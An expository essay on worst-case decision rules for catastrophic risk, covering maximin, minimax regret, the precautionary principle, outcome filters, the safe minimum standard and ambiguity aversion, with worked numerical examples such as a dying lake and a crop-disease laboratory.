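# Worst-case decision rules for catastrophic risks, and the limits they set on which outcomes count

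## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

A worst-case decision rule evaluates an action by its worst possible outcome rather than its likely or average one. People use such rules when a mistake could be catastrophic and nobody can confidently estimate how probable the catastrophe is. A government deciding whether to allow a new pesticide may be in that position, as may engineers choosing how to store nuclear waste. Decision theorists worked out the basic mathematics around the middle of the twentieth century. Since the 1980s a related idea, the precautionary principle, has spread through environmental treaties, and similar reasoning now appears in arguments about advanced AI.

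One strict version, the worst-case test, permits an action only if its worst admitted outcome still meets a stated standard of justification. Anyone can imagine a disaster following from any action, so a rule that counted every imagined disaster could forbid anything. Nearly all defenders of worst-case rules therefore add an outcome filter, a condition that an outcome must meet to be admitted, such as being realistic or foreseeable.

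### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theory studies how people choose and how they ought to choose. It describes a decision in terms of options, states, outcomes and utilities. Options are the actions the chooser can take. States are the ways the world might turn out that the chooser can't control, including what other people will do. An option and a state together produce an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is by the chooser's standard.

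The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a traveller deciding whether to pack an umbrella. The options are to take it or leave it, and the states are rain and no rain. With the umbrella, the traveller has dry clothes and a heavy suitcase whatever the weather, an outcome Hansson values at 15. Without it, the outcome is worth 18 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does.

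If the traveller knows the probability of rain, the standard method is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of rain is one in ten, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, which is higher than the 15 from taking it. If the chance is one in two, leaving it behind has an expected utility of only 9. Taking the umbrella is better whenever the probability of rain is above one in six.

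The calculation needs a probability, and often there isn't a good one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called unknowns that people can measure "risk" and those they cannot "uncertainty". Later writers added a third category, ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines a decision under risk as one where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but there are no reliable probabilities for them. Under ignorance, the list of outcomes is itself incomplete.

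The use of these terms varies across the literature. Hansson uses "ignorance" for a complete lack of probabilities, a usage also found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and "unknown possibilities" when the list of outcomes is incomplete. He also thinks that many real decisions, perhaps most, fall between the textbook categories. In his example, he did not know the probability of rain one morning, but he knew it was between 5 and 99 per cent.

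Ignorance is the hardest of these conditions to reason about, because the feared outcome is not listed in the decision table. Hansson imagines a proposal to introduce a genetically altered earthworm that aerates soil better than the common earthworm and will displace it. Even if biologists showed that every specific fear, such as erosion or disease, was unfounded, he thinks it would not be irrational to reject the proposal because the new worm might do some harm that nobody has thought of. But he does not want people to reason this way about everything, since any decision, even one to raise civil servants' pensions, might have an unforeseen catastrophic consequence.

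### Three rules and a dying lake

Two well-known rules do without probabilities altogether. John von Neumann first proposed maximin as a strategy against an intelligent opponent, and in 1950 Abraham Wald extended it to cases in which the only opponent is nature. Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951. If u(a, s) stands for the utility of option a in state s, and p(s) for the probability of that state, the rules compare with expected utility as follows:

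- Expected utility: multiply u(a, s) by p(s) in every state, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.
- Maximin: find the lowest u(a, s) for each option, and choose the option whose lowest figure is highest.
- Minimax regret: for each state, subtract u(a, s) from the best utility that any option offers in that state. The difference is the regret. Find each option's largest regret, and choose the option for which it is smallest.

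Packing the umbrella is the right choice under both maximin and minimax regret. The worst outcome is 15 with the umbrella and 0 without it, and the largest regret is 3 with it and 15 without it.

These rules recommend different choices in a case from Hansson (1997), *The Limits of Precaution*. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Its managers can add a large quantity of iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions: that the iron acetate will save the lake, which will otherwise die; that the lake will recover either way; and that the lake will die either way. All agree that iron acetate will do some harm to land animals that drink the water, though less than the death of the lake would do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals, for a total of −17 if both happen.

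| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 (regret 0) | −5 (regret 5) | −17 (regret 5) | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 (regret 7) | 0 (regret 0) | −12 (regret 0) | −12 | 7 |

(The first entry appears as 5 in the encyclopedia's own utility table. That is a misprint: the regret of 7 beneath it comes out only if the entry is −5.)

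A manager who follows maximin does nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the iron acetate is −17. A manager who follows minimax regret adds it, because the largest regret from adding it is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. The two managers choose differently even though they agree about every fact and value in the table.

The conflict comes from the column in which the lake dies anyway. There the treatment achieves nothing and its side effect adds to the loss of the lake, which produces the lowest number in the table, so a follower of maximin leaves the lake alone. If the harm to the animals were −0.1 instead of −5, the worst outcomes would be −12.1 with treatment and −12 without it, and the choice would be the same. Maximin uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the size of the gaps between them has no influence. Minimax regret subtracts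 one value from another, so it requires real quantities, and the size of the side effect matters. The treatment has the smaller maximum regret as long as the harm to the animals is less than 6, half the value of the lake.

Under expected utility, the choice depends on the weights the managers give to the three opinions. If they weight them equally, adding iron acetate has an expected utility of −9 and doing nothing has −8, so they do nothing. If they give 0.6 to the opinion that the treatment works and 0.2 to each of the others, adding it has −7.4 and doing nothing has −9.6, so they treat the lake. Treatment is better whenever the probability that it will save the lake exceeds 5/12, or about 42 per cent, however the managers divide the rest between the other two opinions.

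The principle of insufficient reason, which Jacques Bernoulli first formulated, treats events as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Equal weights may therefore seem neutral, but Hansson objects that the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. If "rain" is split into light rain and heavy rain, the probability of a dry day falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the weather has changed. The same problem arises in the lake example. If the opinion that the treatment works is divided into one on which it works quickly and one on which it works slowly, and each of the four resulting opinions is given a quarter, adding iron acetate comes to −8 and doing nothing to −9, which reverses the earlier result.

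Splitting a column in two does not affect maximin, because the lowest number in each row stays the same. But maximin is very sensitive to which columns are in the table. Without the opinion that the lake will die anyway, the worst outcomes become −5 with treatment and −12 without it, so a follower of maximin switches to treating the lake. The same switch happens if all three opinions stay and the table must also include someone's unsupported claim that an untreated lake will give off a gas and kill the people living nearby. A second unsupported claim, that the treated lake will give off a still deadlier gas, would switch the choice back, even though nobody has learned anything new about the lake. An outcome filter is meant to exclude claims like these while keeping the scientists' most pessimistic opinion.

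### The precautionary principle

The cautious choice in the lake case is not obvious, because it seems risky both to pour chemicals into a lake that nobody understands and to do nothing while it may be dying. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson answers that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones, so the precautionary choice is to do nothing. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke had defended minimax regret in 1993, partly because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo by being careful.

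Both sides were trying to state the precautionary principle precisely. The name covers a family of principles that share the idea that a serious threat can justify protective measures before anyone has established its causes or probability. Much of the principle's appeal comes from past failures. Regulators often disregarded suspected harms, such as lung disease from asbestos, for lack of proof, and by the time the proof arrived it was too late to prevent severe damage.

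Two wordings of the precautionary principle dominate the discussion. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) bars states from citing a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps against environmental degradation where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". The other wording comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Johnson Foundation's Wingspread headquarters, and appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The participants also wanted the proponent of an activity to bear the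 burden of proof, and decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. The damage condition describes the feared harm. The evidence condition, which Manson calls a knowledge condition, sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The third part is a remedy, which applies if both conditions are met and may be anything from more research to a ban. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) starts from this analysis.

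The two wordings differ in both their damage conditions and their remedies. Rio applies to serious or irreversible damage, while Wingspread applies to any harm to health or the environment. Turner and Hartzell repeat a point others had made, that strictly speaking Rio requires no precautions. A government can do nothing about a threat and still conform to it, so long as it does not give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The Wingspread participants called for precautions but did not specify who should take them, who should pay, or what counts as a precaution. It might mean giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting its size, or arranging in advance to repair it. Both texts refer to "threats" without specifying how much evidence is needed for a worry to count as one.

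Critics argue that this looseness creates a dilemma, which the philosopher Daniel Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* before giving his own reply. On a weak reading, the principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, which hardly any reasonable person would deny. On a strong reading, it demands precaution against every scientifically plausible and serious hazard, so it can count against the precautions themselves, because they carry their own hazards. The iron acetate, for example, is meant to protect the lake but could harm the animals that drink from it. Steel also argues that maximin and minimax regret can't both be readings of the principle, because a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

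A defender of worst-case reasoning therefore has two questions to answer. The first is what an action's worst outcome must look like for the action to be permissible. Maximin alone does not answer this, because it only ranks the options against one another. It leads the managers to leave the lake alone even though the lake may die. A fixed standard, such as requiring that the lake survive even in the worst case, would reject both of their options.

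The other question is which outcomes the test should include. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a restricted form of maximin, and one of his conditions is that the outcomes be realistic in some adequate sense. Hansson had already concluded in 1997 that anyone who uses maximin as a rule of precaution has to exclude far-away scenarios, and that it is hard to find a principled way to decide which ones to exclude.

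## What it means for an action to be justified under its worst outcome

Maximin ranks options only against one another, so it always picks one, however bad they all are. The worst-case test instead compares each option with a standard, so it may permit several options, one, or none.

In symbols, u(a, s) is again the utility of action a in state s, and F is the set of states that pass the outcome filter. The test permits a if and only if

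min u(a, s) ≥ k, with the minimum taken over every s in F,

where k is the standard, which settles how bad an outcome the chooser may risk.

An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difference between permitting options and ranking them. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on the state of the world, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. That looks far too timid unless some important threshold lies between 5 and 6. Anyone who uses the worst-case test, which permits an option if its worst outcome is at least k, has to decide whether there is such a threshold. If k is 5, both options pass and the chooser may try for the 15. If k is 5.5, only the first option passes, and if k is 6.5, neither does.

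The test and maximin agree under Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, which require that the minimum it guarantees be acceptable and that the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes. If the test's standard is set at the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes, it then permits only the option that maximin picks. Under other conditions, the two can disagree. If someone finds another option whose worst outcome is 6.5, a person following maximin has to switch to it, while a person applying the test with a k of 5 may still choose any of the three.

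### Three standards

An outcome might count as justified because it is tolerable in itself, because refraining could have gone just as badly, or because refraining would have been no better in the same circumstances. These ideas give different standards:

- Fixed floor: the action's worst admitted outcome must reach a level set in advance, for instance that the lake survives.
- Worst against worst: the action's worst admitted outcome must be no worse than the worst admitted outcome of refraining.
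- State by state: in every admitted state, the action must turn out no worse than refraining would have turned out in that state.

Suppose a government is considering a laboratory to study a crop disease. In state A, nothing goes wrong and farmers benefit. In state B, a sample escapes and ruins some harvests. In state C, the disease arrives from abroad, and the laboratory's work reduces the damage. In state D, which is speculative, the laboratory creates an organism that runs out of control and destroys plant life everywhere.

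| | A: nothing goes wrong | B: accident | C: outside threat | D: speculative runaway | Worst without D | Worst with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project | +40 | −30 | −20 | −10,000 | −30 | −10,000 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| Difference | +40 | −30 | +60 | −10,000 | −30 | −10,000 |

(In the bottom row, the last two columns give the smallest difference.)

If the filter excludes D, the project's worst outcome is −30, which is above a floor of −50. The project also passes when the worst outcomes of the two options are compared, because refraining leaves the country exposed to a loss of 80. It fails when the options are compared state by state, because in column B a sample escapes and the country would have been better off by 30 without the laboratory. If the filter admits D, the project's worst outcome is −10,000 and it fails all three standards.

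The state-by-state standard has no single k, because the project must reach 0 in column B and −80 in column C. The easiest way to apply it is to permit the project only if the smallest difference in the bottom row is at least 0. Any action that passes this test also passes worst against worst. In the state where the action does worst, refraining does no better, so refraining's worst outcome is at least as bad as the action's.

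Few useful actions are justified in every state. Buying fire insurance is not, because if the house never burns, the owner would have been richer without it. The advantage of testing each state separately is that the chooser never has to compare outcomes across different states, such as a laboratory accident and a foreign epidemic.

Some methods are even stricter. Computer scientists have studied when a system should replace a working decision policy with a new one learned from data. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) points out that a cautious method can reject a new policy that would beat the old one under every admitted model of the world. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) attributes such rejections to the gap between pessimistic and optimistic evaluations. Suppose the new policy yields 10 in one state and 1 in another, while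 the old policy yields 9 and 0. The new policy is better by 1 in both states, but a method that compares its worst result, 1, with the old policy's best, 9, will reject it.

Both comparative standards also depend on what counts as refraining. If the laboratory already exists, refraining might mean closing it or leaving it alone. Closing it fails the state-by-state standard because the country loses 40 in state A and 60 in state C, and opening a new one fails because of state B. The standard then favours whatever is already in place. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) proves a related result for decisions about whom to treat when hidden factors may distort the data. A rule that maximises the worst-case improvement over a baseline keeps the baseline decision wherever the range of possible treatment effects includes zero. Two doctors with the same evidence could therefore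 keep making opposite decisions because their baselines differed.

### When no option passes

Under a fixed floor, refraining is not always permitted. With D filtered out and the floor at −50, refraining fails because its worst outcome is −80. The laboratory is the only permitted option, so the government has to build it. If the accident in column B were a loss of 60 instead of 30, the laboratory would also fail and the government would have no permitted option. This can't happen under the comparative standards, because refraining is never worse than itself.

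Admitting D has the same effect with the original figures. The worst outcome is −10,000 for the project and −80 for refraining, so neither option meets the floor of −50. In general, no option passes a fixed floor k if k is higher than the best of the options' worst outcomes, which is the value maximin achieves. That value is −30 without D and −80 with it.

One response is to look for another option. Suppose the government could stockpile resistant seed at a cost of 5, which would limit the total loss in state C to 45. The outcomes would be −5, −5, −45 and −5, and the worst of them is above the floor even with D admitted. Dividing an action into parts can also help. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* describes a problem with two components, one that the system can model precisely and one that it can't. It is sensible to use the new policy in the first and keep the old one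 in the second, but a method that evaluates the policy only as a whole keeps the old one in both.

If the government finds no better option, it can lower the floor until one passes, which amounts to falling back on maximin. It would then refrain and accept a possible loss of 80. It could also keep the floor and conclude that every available choice is wrong, but that would not help it choose. A fixed floor therefore needs a second rule for cases where no option meets it.

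### The effect of admitting more outcomes

Adding a state to F can lower an action's minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. So under a fixed floor, a looser filter can make a permitted action impermissible, but never the reverse. The same is true when actions are compared state by state, because each new state adds a comparison that the action has to pass.

The worst-against-worst test behaves differently, because admitting a new state can also lower the standard the project must meet. If the filter admits only A and B, the project's worst outcome is −30 and refraining's is 0, so the test forbids the project. If the filter also admits C, refraining's worst outcome falls to −80 and the test permits the project. Adding D makes the test forbid it again. A supporter of the laboratory might then imagine a state E, in which a foreign disease destroys all crops unless the laboratory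 exists to stop it. In E, refraining yields −20,000 and the project yields 0. If the filter admits E as well, refraining's worst outcome is worse than the project's, so the test permits the project again.

Under this standard, both sides of a dispute have a reason to think up larger disasters, much as the two unsupported claims about gas pulled the lake's managers in opposite directions. Under a fixed floor, the laboratory's supporters gain nothing by proposing E, because it makes refraining look worse but leaves the project's −10,000 unchanged. Anyone who uses worst against worst must therefore take particular care to apply the same filter to disasters from acting and from refraining, since a strict filter for D and a lenient one for E would decide the matter in advance.

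### Expected value under a cap

The worst-case test depends only on an option's worst outcome. A laboratory that might bring a gain of 40 and one that might bring 40,000 both pass or both fail if their worst outcomes are equal. When several options pass, the chooser needs another way to decide among them.

In *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952), the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed a rule that limits worst-case loss. The decision-maker first finds the smallest worst-case loss that any option can achieve, then rules out every option whose worst-case loss exceeds it by more than a chosen amount. Among the remaining options, they pick the one with the best expected value, using probabilities guessed from past experience.

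With D filtered out, the smallest achievable worst-case loss is the project's 30. Suppose experience suggests probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.05 for C. The project's expected value is then −15.5 and refraining's is −4. If the government tolerates a worst-case loss up to 50 above the minimum, the cap is 80 and both options are allowed, so it refrains because that has the higher expected value. If it tolerates only 20 above the minimum, the cap is 50 and refraining is ruled out. The government must then run the project, although it thinks an accident very likely.

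Hodges and Lehmann designed the rule for estimation problems, and statisticians still use it for them. *Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes estimating an unknown quantity from one noisy measurement. Reporting the measurement itself gives an average error of 1, on a suitable scale, whatever the true value is. Under the Hodges–Lehmann rule, a statistician accepts an average error of up to 1 + t, where t is a small allowance, to do better when an earlier guess about the quantity is right.

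In such problems the cap is equivalent to distrusting the guess by a certain amount. The statistician gives the guessed probabilities a weight of 1 − ε and supposes that the remaining ε could follow any distribution at all, including the most damaging. The size of ε depends on t. Each option then has the score

(1 − ε) × expected value under the guess + ε × worst outcome.

The second term shows why the rule still needs an outcome filter. With a more hopeful guess of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and nothing for D, the project's expected value is 13 and refraining's is −8. But if D is still on the list of states, any ε above about 0.2 per cent makes refraining score higher. The original form of the rule gives a similar result. With D included, the smallest worst-case loss is 80, and the project remains permissible only if the government tolerates a loss at least 9,920 greater than that.

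Hodges and Lehmann set the cap relative to the best achievable worst case, so at least one option always satisfies it. However, the cap does not limit how bad that best achievable worst case can be. The chooser must also decide how much worse than that an option's worst case may be, and which probabilities to guess.

### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists developed a rule that limits the cost of precaution instead. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup observed that some renewable resources have a critical zone. A species is in this zone when it has so few members or so little habitat left that any further decline risks extinction. A society meets the safe minimum standard for the species by keeping it out of that zone.

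Ciriacy-Wantrup compared the standard to a minimax strategy in a game against nature, which is maximin stated in terms of losses. Read strictly, this means protecting the species whenever protection costs less than the largest loss that extinction could bring. Bishop (1977), in *The Economics of Endangered Species*, raised two objections. First, if the largest possible loss were $300 million, a strict follower would pay $299,999,999 to avoid it, however unlikely it was. Second, nobody knows the largest possible loss, because nobody can list all the uses a species might turn out to have. Few people would have guessed, for example, that a drug like penicillin would come from a fungus.

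Bishop's practical version is to protect the species unless the costs of doing so are "unacceptably large", much as a homeowner insures a house if the premium is affordable. He applied it to the California condor, of which about 50 remained. Drilling for oil and gas in the bird's last major nesting area would almost certainly have made it extinct. He estimated that protecting it would cost at most about $3 million a year, roughly one per cent of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

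This version is attractive because it requires an estimate only of what protection gives up, which is usually easier to estimate than the loss from extinction. In the laboratory example, refraining gives up at most 60, the difference in state C. If the filter admits D, the government refrains unless it finds 60 too much to give up, and it doesn't have to defend the figure of 10,000.

Economists had hoped that game theory would justify the standard, but *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991) showed that two equally plausible games give opposite answers. *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices* (Rogers and Sinden, 1993) describes both games for a forest that a logging company wants to cut. Suppose logging is worth 1 and a future disease would cause a loss of 100 if nobody had a cure. In the insurance game, the disease may or may not come, and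 a species in the forest would certainly cure it. The worst outcome is −99 with logging and 0 with preservation, so a follower of minimax preserves the forest. In the lottery game, the disease will certainly come, and the species may or may not cure it. Logging then yields −99 either way, while preservation yields −100 if the species proves useless, so a follower of minimax logs the forest.

The result of the lottery game depends on a state in which the precaution sacrifices something and achieves nothing, like the column in which the lake dies anyway. If the chooser combines the two games and admits every state, logging's worst outcome is still better by 1. An outcome filter that excludes far-fetched stories doesn't change this, because a species that doesn't cure a disease isn't far-fetched.

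Later defenders made the standard more flexible. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, call it a "soft constraint". Analysts work out what full protection would cost, and society then decides whether to pay. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer suggested that a proposal to let a species die out should trigger a thorough public decision process, so that nobody could give up a species for slightly more ground beef. The economist Charles Perrings had proposed counting the largest loss that decision-makers find believable. Bishop and Scott object that decision-makers may change their view of what is believable after the extinction, when it is too late to act.

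None of this settles how large a cost must be to count as unacceptable. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, treats that as a question about fairness between generations, since people now alive pay for protection while later ones bear most of the risk. Rogers and Sinden surveyed residents of two towns in New South Wales about 561 hectares of old forest that sheltered 18 rare or threatened species. Sparing the forest would cost local sawmills $900,000 in profit and four jobs. Most respondents were willing to give up some regional income to save the species. In the United States, Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998), in *Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*, examined the protection of endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers and found the Endangered Species Act consistent with the safe minimum standard.

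The standard considers species one at a time, but a cost that is acceptable for one may not be acceptable for thousands. Bishop acknowledged this problem in 1977. He thought most species would cost far less to protect than the condor, whose remaining habitat lay over possible oil and gas, but he left the total cost to later research.

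## Arguments from decision theory for and against worst-case reasoning

Under the safe minimum standard, people avoid the worst case only if the cost is acceptable. The philosopher John Rawls put a similar limit on maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and many later defences of worst-case reasoning start from his argument. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, rich or poor, healthy or ill. He thought people in this "original position" would follow maximin and pick the rules under which the worst-off do best.

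Rawls did not recommend maximin for every decision. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes him as calling it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which three features mark out. Gardiner adopted these features in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) and added a fourth. Maximin is then the right rule when:

- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
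- the choosers care little for anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the choosers can't accept;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the argument with two offers. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The second offer guarantees a tolerable outcome. The first adds at most $50, which matters little compared with being shot, and without probabilities the chooser has no grounds for treating being shot as too unlikely to worry about. Gardiner concludes that taking the first offer would be foolhardy.

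Requiring outcomes to be realistic is an outcome filter, and it is slightly at odds with the lack of probabilities. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made some judgement about how probable it is.

### Insurance, climate change and a job in Chicago

Gardiner illustrates his principle with insurance, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and a year's fire insurance costs $400. Losing the house would be unacceptable, fire is a realistic threat, and most owners would not much miss the $400, so the principle recommends buying the policy. If the premium were $100,000, they would miss it badly, and the principle would no longer recommend the policy. In both cases the principle matches what sensible people do.

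But fire insurance is a poor test because it doesn't meet the condition about probabilities. Insurers can set premiums because they know roughly how often houses burn. If one house in a thousand burns each year, the expected loss is $300, and the owner pays an extra $100 for protection against ruin. An owner who thinks that losing $300,000 is more than a thousand times as bad as losing $400 would already buy the insurance by maximizing expected utility.

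Climate change is closer to what Gardiner had in mind. The climate system is too complex for anyone to assign reliable probabilities to the size and timing of the damage, which could be catastrophic. On the gains forgone, he cites the view that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds it implausible that governments could care so little about that cost. If nations followed maximin, they would spend a great deal at once, energy prices would rise, and more people would be poor or out of work.

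Gardiner had expected these disagreements. He held that they concern whether climate change meets the principle's conditions, not the principle itself. The economist Jonathan Aldred offered a stronger defence in 2013, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. On his reading, people care little for further gains when some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This condition would then hold even if cutting emissions were expensive. The defence works less well if more expensive energy also causes deaths, because then both cutting and not cutting emissions lead to the same kind of loss.

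The argument also depends on the cautious option guaranteeing an acceptable minimum. Deep cuts in emissions make catastrophic warming less likely, but if it could still happen, the worst outcome with the cuts is a catastrophe too, plus the cost of the cuts. A follower of maximin might then refuse to cut emissions, for the same reason the lake's managers did nothing.

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a guide to ordinary life. In a 1975 critique of Rawls, he described someone in New York with two job offers. One job is dull, badly paid and in the city. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago, and taking it requires catching a plane. Because the plane might crash, a follower of maximin takes the dull job, however safe flying is. By the same reasoning, they could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

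Under Gardiner's conditions, maximin does not apply to the Chicago job, because airlines have crash statistics and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. The second reason would be enough even if the plane were a new type with no safety record. These conditions therefore avoid Harsanyi's objection, but only by confining maximin to choices in which people give up almost nothing by being cautious. This leads to the complaint that the principle is trivial. Sunstein observes that people who can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1 should obviously pay, and that disputes over law and policy are seldom like this.

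Harsanyi and other economists also objected that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Such a person would accept something almost terrible rather than a near certainty of great wealth with a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. Sunstein rejects this objection where probabilities are truly unknown, since the chooser doesn't know that the chance is one in a million. He concedes that it has force when people know the range in which a probability lies. If the probability of a disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, a follower of maximin still gives up everything else to avoid it.

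Gardiner claims that his principle matches people's intuitions about central cases of precaution. The philosopher Mariam Thalos replies in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that precaution consists of many separate practices, which she illustrates with examples from navigation. She argues that these practices suit different stages of dealing with a problem, from first confronting it to resolving it, so no single decision rule can capture them all. If she is right, Gardiner's principle does not define precaution, but it might still be a good rule for one stage, the final choice among options whose outcomes people have already listed.

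### Ellsberg's urn

Gardiner's argument depends on how much the choosers value further gains. Another defence of pessimism starts from how people bet when they don't know the odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the table shows what four bets on its colour pay.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
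|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. No single probability for black can explain both choices, because people who prefer A to B must think black is less likely than red, which has a probability of 1/3, while those who prefer D to C must think it is more likely.

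The two choices also violate what Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100, so yellow should not affect either choice. Without the yellow column, the choice between C and D is the same as that between A and B. People who choose A and D are avoiding the bets with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

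In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this attitude a precise form, maxmin expected utility. The chooser uses a set M of probability assignments instead of one. Each option gets the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it:

V(a) = min Σ p(s) × u(a, s), with the sum over all states s and the minimum over every p in M.

The chooser then picks the option with the highest V. Suppose M allows any number of black balls from 20 to 40, and each dollar counts as one unit of utility. Bet A is worth 33.3 and bet B only 22.2, its value if there are 20 black balls. Bet C is worth 55.6, its value if there are 20 yellow balls, and bet D is worth 66.7. So the chooser takes A and D, as Ellsberg's bettors do.

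Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy six axioms chooses as if using this formula with some set M. Four of the axioms are familiar from expected utility theory: the chooser ranks all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the chooser prefers at least one option to another.

The other two axioms concern hedging. Take a bettor who finds a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally attractive. If the bettor tosses a fair coin to decide which to make, the overall chance of winning is exactly 1/3, however many black balls there are. Under the axiom of uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good options is therefore at least as good as either. Under the remaining axiom, certainty independence, mixing two options with the same guaranteed payment never changes which is better,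 because a guaranteed payment hedges nothing. Expected utility theory has a stronger requirement, that mixing in any third option, even a risky one, leaves the order unchanged.

The formula gives the same choices as maximin if M contains every possible probability assignment, and the same choices as expected utility if M contains only one. The defence therefore supports considering the worst case alone only when the evidence rules out no probability assignments. Otherwise, M limits the pessimism and can exclude some outcomes, because a state has no influence on the choice if every assignment in M gives it zero probability.

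Many people avoid ambiguity, but that doesn't show that it is rational to do so. Suppose a bettor who prefers D to C can wait to choose until someone announces whether the ball is yellow, and plans to bet on black if it isn't. If the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is somewhere between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3. A bettor who updates every probability in the set and applies the formula again now bets on red, against the plan. Foreseeing this, the bettor might pay not to hear the announcement.

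Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein raised difficulties of this type in 2009. One response is that a bettor who foresees the problem can commit to D at the start. Committing is easy when betting on an urn but hard for a government that regulates a technology for decades, learns as it goes, and can't bind its successors. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the existing models had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposes that a rational chooser should aim to make robust choices rather than to avoid ambiguity, and argues that such choices may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

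A more radical objection is that there are no unknown probabilities. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, and this doesn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. He also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

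### Caution when the odds are known

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends caution even when the probabilities are known. She considers someone choosing between law school and music school. A successful career is worth 10 in music and 1 in law, and failure in either is worth 0. The chance of success is 10 per cent in music and 99 per cent in law, so expected utility narrowly favours music, by 1 to 0.99. Buchak thinks a person could still reasonably choose law, because people have only one life and may differ in how willing they are to give up a safe career for a small chance of a much better one.

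Her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a function r that represents this attitude. The chooser lists an option's outcomes from worst to best, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and computes

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each improvement on it multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements lose most of their weight. A 99% chance of a legal career worth 1 then makes law school worth 0.99² × 1, or about 0.98, while a 10% chance of a musical career worth 10 makes music school worth 0.1² × 10 = 0.1. Law school would still rank higher if a musical career were worth 90.

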